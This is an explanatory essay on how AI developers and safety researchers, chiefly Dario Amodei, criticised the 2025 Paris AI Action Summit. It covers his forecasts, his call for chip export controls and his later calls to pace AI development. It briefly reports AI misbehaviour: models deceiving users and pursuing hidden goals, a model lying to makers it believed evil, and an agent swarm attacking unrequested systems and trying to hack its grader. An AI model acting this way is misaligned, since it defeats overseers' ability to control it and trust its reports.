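# What AI Developers and Safety Researchers Said Against the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

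## What the Paris summit was and what it was expected to deliver

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Heads of state and government attended, as did company executives, researchers and campaigners. It was the third in a series that the United Kingdom had started fifteen months earlier as a meeting about the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and some of the people who build those systems or study their risks were disappointed by it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign the closing text, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Center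 for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Attendance was capped at 100 people, representing 30 countries, according to CSIS. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day, and recognises that they could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to write national policies in light of them. The meeting also led to two projects, according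 to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. One was a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The other was the UK's AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with a remit to test AI systems and research their safety. Ten governments, not including China, and the EU also joined leading developers in a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

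The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network, as the UK government announced in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), whose title shows that the agenda had begun to broaden before France took over. The statement still put safety first and covered it in some detail, describing models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

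Seoul left three pieces of work for Paris. The ministers planned to identify risk thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. They expected the final version of Bengio's report by the same date. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen companies each promised that by the summit they would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

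### How France changed the agenda

The declaration that leaders signed at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) already referred to an upcoming "AI Action Summit" in France, so governments had almost nine months to object to the loss of the word "safety". Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained the change of name in a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). She said that talk of safety tends to focus attention on risks and keeps people from "being on the front foot". The hosts also wanted the word "action" to show, after two summits, that they were "not just meeting to meet".

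France's intended results were quite different from those on Seoul's list. In the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note to EU ministers dated 26 November, the French government proposed three possible main deliverables: a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, better information and standards on AI's environmental footprint, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. The risks named in the note are misinformation, discriminatory bias, threats to citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a widening digital divide. The note does not mention risk thresholds, or the two concerns that had set Bletchley apart from earlier AI diplomacy, catastrophic harm and loss of control.

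Preparation ran along five tracks, each under its own envoy. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes them as follows.

| Track | Envoy | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform to fund and share open data, models and tools |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to measure AI's effects on jobs |
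| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption of AI, respect for copyright, pay for creators |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Shared science, technical tools and standards for safety and security |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A common framework to connect scattered international initiatives |

Safety, which had been the whole subject of the first summit, thus became part of one of five tracks. The organisers still called safety and security "central to trust" in their description of the track, and more than 20 states, some 50 civil society groups and around 30 companies took part in the work. But the track also had to cover cybersecurity, manipulated information, ethics and discrimination. On severe risks, the organisers promised work on malicious use. They also undertook to "take stock" of the safety promises that leading AI companies had already made, which is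 much less than negotiating new ones. The published description of the track does not mention thresholds or people losing control of AI systems.

The organisers made a case for the wider agenda in the press kit. Only seven countries, including France, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. A few private companies held most of the market, and the organisers worried that poorer countries would become only customers for a technology they had no part in shaping. They also worried about energy, because the AI sector was forecast to use ten times as much in 2026 as in 2023. These concerns explain why a host that wanted India and African governments to take part would not simply repeat the Bletchley summit, though they are not arguments against working on catastrophic risk.

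National interest also shaped the agenda. Writing in the journal *Tech Policy Press* the week before the summit, Neuillé saw the new agenda as part of a French effort to gain independence from the larger powers and promote domestic companies, especially the model developer Mistral AI. Macron was open about this when he closed the first day, telling investors that they had to choose Europe and France for AI and that "this is exactly what this summit is about" (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

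The summit was far larger than its predecessors, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries by CSIS's count. Its size gave France a better showcase but made consensus much harder to reach. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), over 800 people had worked in the preparatory groups since the summer of 2024. The two official days closed an "AI Action Week" that began on 6 February with a scientific conference, followed by a cultural weekend. On 11 February, while leaders met in plenary session at the Grand Palais, companies and investors held a business day at Station F, a start-up campus across the city.

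### What the summit produced

The AI Action Summit produced a short diplomatic text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It sets out six priorities, from narrowing digital divides to coordinating international governance, and gives safety one brief paragraph. A draft had leaked by 10 February, according to Improve the News' *AI Action Summit Draft Declaration Leaked* (2025), so critics could attack the wording before anyone signed it.

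Published counts of the signatories vary. The version that the French presidency released on 11 February has 73 numbered entries, but it lists Estonia twice and includes fifteen organisations, among them the United Nations, a French university and the AI company Hugging Face, which leaves 57 countries. A copy on the Canadian prime minister's website, credited to the AI Action Summit (2025), adds Cambodia and omits most of the organisations, giving 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, an environmental events organisation, counts 61 countries plus those two bodies, while CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs combined. Fifty-eight is the safest figure because a full list of names supports it.

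China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, did not, and their decision not to sign dominated the news coverage. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the 58 signatories too. The Paris statement had about twice as many countries behind it as the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28, but it lacked the home governments of most leading Western AI developers.

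The summit produced a new institution for public-interest AI called Current AI. The partnership, founded by Tisné, the summit's envoy for that track, pays for open datasets, open-source tools and ways of auditing AI systems. It started with $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropic foundations, among others, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). The newswire version of the announcement adds a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

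On the environment, the summit mostly produced new forums. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union launched a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable Artificial Intelligence to develop common methods for measuring AI's environmental impact. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counted 91 partners on launch day, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. Six days later, UNEP's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counted over 100, including eleven countries. The International Energy Agency promised an observatory on AI's demand for electricity, and signatories of the Paris statement welcomed a network of observatories for jobs.

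Macron announced €109 billion of private investment, French and foreign, in AI in France over the coming years. According to a breakdown that Stargardter compiled for Reuters, this included up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield. Together, these would make up nearly two thirds of the total if the UAE invests the full amount. Some of the pledges were not new. Amazon's, for instance, includes €1.2 billion that the company had promised the previous May.

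The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) sets aside €20 billion of that for "gigafactories", four computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. According to CSIS, €150 billion came from a private initiative of more than 60 European companies and investors, and the Commission was to add the other €50 billion. These sums are pledges and targets spread over years, so they don't show how much has been spent. Still, the French investment total alone was about 280 times the starting fund of Current AI, the summit's main public-interest project.

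There was less to announce on safety. The International AI Safety Report, the finished version of the study commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley, came out shortly before the summit. It involved 96 experts, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, from the British trade association techUK, lists the report among the summit's four main outcomes. This is generous to the hosts, since the project predates the French agenda, but its publication did complete one of the three tasks from Seoul. France announced INESIA, its counterpart to a safety institute, on 3 February, and China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese equivalent. Bengio spent the week discussing the risks of frontier models at side events. According to Caroli, the debate on safety that week was lively but took place well away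 from the main stage.

### The first verdicts, by date

- **5 February 2025:** Hugo Neuillé, *Tech Policy Press*.
- **Around the signing on 11 February:** the Future of Life Institute, in an appeal to governments that CSIS reported.
- **11 February:** Dario Amodei, on the website of Anthropic; the date comes from Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the AI Action Summit a ‘missed opportunity’*.
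- **Within days of the close:** a member of the summit's steering committee, on the blog of the non-profit coalition behind Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*.
- **The week after the summit:** Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, on the website of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.
- **February 2025, day not given:** Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, on the University of Oxford's AI ethics website.
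- **Undated:** Kak and Myers West, on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

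## Dario Amodei's statement that the summit was a missed opportunity

Amodei published a short, mostly polite statement on 11 February on the website of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thanked the French government for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together, and welcomed the safety plans that more than a dozen frontier developers had promised to follow. But he criticized the summit's priorities. Because the technology was moving so fast, he wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda: keeping democracies in the lead, the security risks of AI, and the economic upheaval it might cause. He used the phrase "missed opportunity" only in the last paragraph.

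Press reports described Amodei's criticism more narrowly than he did. Euronews (2025) reported that he was disappointed that the summit had not done more about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Amodei's statement does not use the term, and two of its three subjects, geopolitics and jobs, fall outside what most people mean by AI safety. The summit handled some of the three subjects much better than others.

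### The premise about time

Amodei's case for urgency depends on his forecast that AI systems will be comparable to a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that this would happen "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030.

Amodei was more exact the day after the US vice-president, JD Vance, addressed the summit, when he spoke on a Paris stage with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Gee (2026) published a transcript of the conversation in *Letters #314/315*. Amodei described a model that can do anything a human can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, on tasks that take from minutes to months. His guess was 2026 or 2027, this time without the "possibly". Asked what he meant by a missed opportunity, he returned to the comparison with a country. If ten million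 people smarter than anyone alive suddenly formed a new state, he said, every other government would want to know what they intended. He said delegates at Bletchley had discussed such questions, and he hoped that future summits would "reclaim this mantle".

If Amodei was right, governments had perhaps one or two more summits before such systems existed. He therefore treated a summit spent on other things as a serious loss, though a diplomat might have seen it as one of many.

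### Chips and the democratic lead

The first of Amodei's three demands was that democracies stay ahead in AI and that authoritarian states do not use it to achieve military dominance. He wanted governments to pay much more attention to the AI supply chain, meaning chips, the equipment that makes them, and cybersecurity. He also wanted free societies to use AI "judiciously" in their own defence.

The statement does not mention export controls, which bar the sale of certain goods to certain countries. Amodei and his company were blunter elsewhere. That winter the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that seemed remarkably cheap, and some observers concluded that American restrictions on chips no longer mattered much. Amodei told ChinaTalk the week before the summit that these observers had misread the trend. The cost of a given capability had been falling for years, he said,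 while developers kept spending more on training because better models were worth so much. On this view, a shortage of chips would still hold a Chinese developer back. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic to a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. At Davos the following month, in a second conversation that Gee transcribed, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would make a profit on the casings.

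The summit did nothing about any of this. None of its five preparatory tracks covered the chip supply chain. The investments that Macron and von der Leyen announced would help democracies in a general way by putting more computing power in Europe, but much of the money pledged to France was to come from the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy.

The charge is accurate here, but a little unfair. France had invited China and could hardly ask it to help plan an embargo against itself. If Amodei wanted a meeting about denying technology to authoritarian governments, it needed different participants. The few countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines can settle export controls among themselves.

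### Misuse and loss of control

Amodei named two security dangers. The first was misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors, for example to make chemical or biological weapons. The second was what he called the autonomous risks of powerful AI, that a system might act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. As evidence, he cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's own research, which had found that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals even after training that looks harmless.

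Amodei described some of this research on stage. In 2023 Anthropic had tested whether its models could supply information useful for making biological weapons that people could not find on Google or in a textbook. He said the models were just beginning to do so, though not yet to a dangerous degree, and that the company now repeated the test with each new model and showed the results to national security officials. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have good values and then told it that the people at Anthropic were secretly evil. The model reasoned that it was good and its makers were not, and began to lie to them.

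Amodei asked governments to help measure these dangers in any models developers build in their countries, including through outside evaluators, and to enforce openness about the companies' safety plans.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk at the summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to find hotels around Paris at short notice, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh counted himself among the safety researchers who had expected the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley, so disappointment may have influenced his account, but the CSIS account of the week agrees with his.

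The best defence came from Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the non-profit Partnership on AI. She told Axios, in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), that the right conversations were happening because the right people had come, even if the official programme produced no tangible progress. That may well be true, but Amodei was asking for government action, and conversations don't commit governments to anything. This complaint is the best supported of his three.

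### Jobs and the Economic Index

Amodei's third subject was work. He wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might bring the largest change to the global labour market in human history. He proposed to begin with measurement. That week his company released the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use Claude for and whether they use it to help with a task or hand it over completely. He wanted governments to use their much greater resources for similar monitoring, and eventually to make sure that everyone shares in the gains.

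On this point the summit did roughly what Amodei asked for by backing the network of observatories for jobs, though his statement does not mention the network. He could fairly have replied that observatories only monitor changes, and that his forecast left little time for monitoring, but the first step he proposed was to "monitor and observe".

An index built on one company's customers also has limits. It records what people do with Claude but cannot show whether anyone lost a job as a result. Statistical agencies and tax authorities are better placed to find that out.

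At Davos in January 2026, the moderator said that economists still saw no discernible effect of AI on employment. Amodei agreed that there had been none when he first warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years. He thought an effect might now be starting to show in software, including at Anthropic, where he could foresee needing fewer junior and mid-level staff. This is an argument for starting to measure early, since it is hard to measure a change without figures from before it began.

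### How the forecast has held up

Amodei expected the people who ignored him to look bad in hindsight. Soon after the summit, he said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that people would look back in 2026 and 2027, and that "some people" at the conference "are going to look like fools" (Reece, 2025).

He also told the Paris audience that they could check his prediction by watching whether AI models were becoming able to do AI research. He said his dates would be on track if, by the end of 2025, models had raised the productivity of making AI systems by 50%, or even doubled it. If the effect was much smaller, he would move towards Hassabis's view that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five years.

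Nobody seems to have published a figure for December 2025. A month later, when the Davos moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his dates, he said they would not turn out to be "that far off" and cited engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote any code themselves. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below two.

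METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

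METR measured the speed of progress, which is not quite the same as the productivity Amodei meant. It also thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably played a larger part in late 2025. So the doubling seems to have come most of a year after the date he set. It is still unclear whether he was right about the weaker part of his test, a 50% gain by the end of 2025.

His dates have slipped by a similar amount. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might arrive within as little as one to two years, which points to 2027 or the start of 2028. About five months later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if existing trends held for another year or two, or until mid-2027 or mid-2028. At the end of November 2026, he wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without human help. A true country of geniuses would include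 many first-rate AI researchers, so by his own account it did not exist yet.

What has happened since is still much closer to his forecast than to the mood in Paris. By the middle of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the major developers, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. The second of the two years he named, 2027, has not begun, and his outer limit of 2030 looks more likely to hold than it did when he set it.

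### Whether governments should have believed him

None of this was known in February 2025, and a government can reasonably refuse to plan around a prediction from someone who sells the product. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, went further and praised the summit for setting such fears aside. He argued that the danger of AI escaping human control was speculative and had always distracted from real risks such as biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He used Amodei's phrase to make the opposite complaint, calling the American and British refusal to sign the Paris statement "a missed opportunity" to dismiss the speculative risks for good. Tasioulas and colleagues, who criticised the summit on other grounds, also welcomed its move away from talk of existential threats.

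Amodei had given the doubters some support by sharing a stage with an equally well-informed rival who expected AGI later. He also told the audience that the world needed evidence of the risks perhaps ten times stronger than what it had, and that such evidence might not exist, because nobody knew for certain how real the risks were. Some of his allies then repeated his forecast without his caution. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that he predicted human-level AI by 2027, which is closer to his guess on stage than to the "possibly" in his published text.

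Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that it was reckless for governments not to take seriously the possibility that the companies would do what they said they would, even if governments did not accept the forecasts as a "proven roadmap". He pointed to hundreds of billions of dollars of new investment in US AI infrastructure, and to difficult mathematics and coding tests that models had passed in quick succession over the previous three months.

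This reply holds for most of what Amodei requested. Outside testing of models, published safety plans and better labour statistics cost little and would be useful even if his dates were off by ten years. MacCarthy himself wanted government institutes to keep testing models for dangerous capabilities, so he and Amodei agreed about misuse. The reply is weaker for export controls, which reduce companies' sales and worsen relations with China, so a government that doubted the forecast had good reason to hesitate over them.

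A later incident also weakened the distinction between real and speculative risks. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the damage was minimal, but it was a small, real case of the loss of control that MacCarthy had called far-fetched. Amodei added that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

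Amodei has since been kinder to the sceptics than he was on the podcast. In his June 2026 essay, he granted that in earlier years AI had looked like a fairly ordinary technology to anyone judging it by what it could do at the time. He said its radical effects had not yet appeared, so designing the right policies would have been hard "even if there had been the will to act".

### Racing and cooperating at once

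In his statement, Amodei urges democracies to win the AI race and the world to talk more about safety. It is not obvious that both are possible. Speed leaves less time for testing, and a country trying to keep chips from its rival will find it harder to agree on safety rules with it.

Amodei said in Paris that almost every decision he made felt "balanced on the edge of a knife", because authoritarian countries could win if Anthropic and its peers built too slowly, and the risks he and Hassabis had described could prevail if they built too fast. He called for some structure of governance outside the companies because such decisions were too big for any one person, but he did not say how countries he regarded as adversaries would fit into it.

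Amodei gave a clearer answer at Davos. Hassabis had said that a slightly slower pace might be good for the world. Amodei agreed that he would prefer it but thought it impossible, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he argued, the only race left would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, "which I'm very confident we can work out". On this reasoning, export controls would create a lead, and those ahead could use some of that lead to work on safety.

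The plan is coherent, but it depends on three conditions. The export controls have to work, but Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI this way. The resulting lead has to be long enough to solve the safety problems. The companies also have to use that lead to solve them, although Anthropic and its American competitors were racing one another too.

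Ó hÉigeartaigh saw more room for cooperation than Amodei did. Chinese experts had come to Paris to call for joint work on AI risks. China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any terrorist or criminal group, so they share an interest in keeping powerful models away from such groups. He suggested separate talks on security, closely tied to technical experts, and thought a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might help bring them together. Such talks would suit Amodei's second demand much better than a summit of 100 countries, but they would not address his first.

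### From faster governments to slower AI

In February 2025, Amodei wrote that "we must accelerate our actions to match accelerating AI progress". He wanted faster political action to keep up with the technology. By September 2026, he wanted the technology itself to slow down.

In the June essay, Amodei listed what safety advocates, including Anthropic, had sought until then: transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on work. These closely match his three requests in Paris. He wrote that they had "felt like all that was possible" but were "not enough". He proposed that qualified outsiders test every sufficiently large model for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments would have the power to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. For workers, he suggested wage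 insurance and tax incentives to discourage layoffs, with long-term income support if job losses proved large and permanent.

Amodei was as firm on China in the June essay as he had been in Paris. He argued that democracies should form a coalition, share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, and keep admitting members until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a more capable, badly aligned swarm might do. He still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now believed an extra year or two could be useful. He proposed that companies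 give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. Eight months earlier he had argued that the difficulty of enforcing such an agreement ruled out slowing down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he applauded a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backed three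 bills in Congress on chips.

Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. If a model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

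The delay may be a large commercial sacrifice, but Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it gains society very little time. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei wants legislators to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers, which would postpone it by about two months.

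Lifland's larger objection is to Amodei's treatment of international coordination. Amodei had faulted the Paris summit for neglecting a global conversation about risk, but his latest essay rarely mentions coordination between countries and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with Beijing.

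## What other AI company leaders said, and the question of self-interest

Of the people running the leading Western AI companies in February 2025, only Amodei seems to have publicly criticised the summit as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI sounded pleased with it. Arthur Mensch of Mistral used it to win customers, and Microsoft's representative politely declined to assess it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared several of Amodei's worries, but the remarks that the press treated as his judgment on the summit date from before it had an outcome. Meta's leaders appear to have published no verdict.

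### What they said about the summit

Altman came closest to judging the summit when he told Axios that it had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. He said people were excited and thought that maybe they could work out how to make the technology safe. According to Fox News (2025), he also said on 11 February that he had liked much of Vance's speech, especially its emphasis on the scale of the economic opportunity, but this was praise for one speaker, not for the summit. OpenAI (2025) had predicted on 7 February that Paris would be "another important milestone" towards responsible AI, though companies tend to say such things before a summit.

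OpenAI's executives confirmed part of Amodei's complaint, though they didn't present it as a criticism. They told Axios that in private meetings government leaders had been more interested in getting large data centres built in their own countries than in discussing safety.

Hassabis is quoted in Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) as saying that agreeing on international rules "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". The article came out on 10 February, the day before the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. He was talking about the decline of international cooperation in general, and his example was climate policy. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), published three days after the close, repeats the quote and links it to the summit's "inconclusive outcome", which makes it easy to misread as a reaction to the summit. Hassabis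 did post about the summit on X on 12 February. Blockchain News' *AI Action Summit Highlights Opportunities and Risks in AI Development* (2025) summarises the post as stressing collaboration and a balance between opportunities and risks. If that summary is accurate, the post was diplomatic and said little for or against the summit.

Hassabis and Amodei mostly agreed. Hassabis warned that autonomous AI systems would become more dangerous in the wrong hands as they became more useful. He was surprised that economists and philosophers were not spending more time on what society should look like after AGI. But Amodei wanted democracies to protect their lead by controlling the supply of chips, while Hassabis worried that countries racing to deny each other a technological edge could make choices that harm humanity.

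Hassabis did not speak for all of Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The day before it opened, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that global conversations about AI usually focused on the risks and too little on the opportunities, according to EMEA Tribune's *‘Important’ to regulate AI but it’s ‘tricky’* (2025). Manyika would presumably have welcomed the French agenda's emphasis on opportunities over risks, which Amodei disliked.

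Mensch said on stage that Europe and the world needed to adopt AI faster, and his company announced several commercial deals at the summit, as French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* reported. We can't infer from either what he thought of the diplomacy.

Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's delegation, published *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* on behalf of the company the following week. She wrote that she would discuss what should happen next "rather than review the week's activities". Her first priority was the science of AI risk. She wanted everyone with a stake in advanced AI to read the International AI Safety Report closely, and she wanted more research to fill the gaps in its evidence. Crampton treated the report as work to build on, while Amodei had cited it to show what the summit had neglected.

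Meta's best-known comments from those weeks were about the European Union. On 4 February Joel Kaplan, its new head of global policy, said at a company event in Brussels that Meta would not sign the current draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he called the draft's extra rules "unworkable". At the summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that governments should support open-source AI, according to heise online's *Yann LeCun does not believe in the future of generative AI*. Kaplan was objecting to EU rules and LeCun was making a request of governments, so neither man was judging the summit.

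### What they wanted and what they got

| Company | What its leaders wanted from governments | What the summit week brought |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lighter European rules | Sympathy from Macron, no change in the law |
| Mistral | Computing infrastructure that Europeans own and run | Large investment pledges, many from outside Europe |
| Google DeepMind | International rules and cooperation | A non-binding text without the US or the UK |
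| Microsoft | More risk research, common reporting, open-source safety tools | A new fund for safety tools |
| Meta | Lighter European rules, support for open-source AI | Money for open-source tools, no change to the EU code |

In an opinion piece in *Le Monde* on 8 February, Altman praised French investment in AI research and urged the EU to create better conditions for the technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*. He wrote that governments "must allow innovators to innovate". Macron already partly agreed. He told French regional newspapers that having no rules was dangerous but that Europe might give itself too many, and he hoped for flexibility in the AI Act to help European startups, Zawya reported. The summit had no power to amend the act.

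The €109 billion pledged to France was a mixed result for Mensch. At another Paris conference on 12 February, he said that Europe should own and operate its AI infrastructure so that the profits would not simply flow back to the big American cloud companies, according to The Next Web's *Mistral CEO* (2025). Much of the pledged money was foreign, so it would pay for data centres in France that might not be under French or European control.

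Microsoft made modest requests and got some of what it asked for that week. ROOST, a non-profit that offers free online safety tools, launched at the summit with $27 million for its first four years and support from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, among others. Crampton also welcomed a new framework through which companies voluntarily report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to use it, but it came out before the summit, so the hosts deserve little credit for it.

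Kaplan plainly did not think the Paris summit had settled his dispute with the EU. Days later, at the Munich Security Conference, he warned that Meta would turn to President Trump whenever it felt the EU was treating it unfairly (Hetzner, 2025, *Zuckerberg’s new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump*).

The companies that wanted investment, customers or a friendlier mood did fairly well. Hassabis and Amodei did worse because they needed governments to agree with each other or take on new duties. This difference may explain why other executives had little to complain about, even if some thought Amodei was right about the risks.

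### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's critics attributed his complaint to self-interest, and Vance gave a version of this argument at the summit. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments ought to ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Harrison (2025) treated this as a point about incentives in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*. Vance also argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). He spoke on the day Amodei published his statement, but these remarks did not single out Anthropic.

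Eight months after the summit, White House adviser David Sacks criticized Anthropic by name. On 14 October 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, replied to a post by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, then accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

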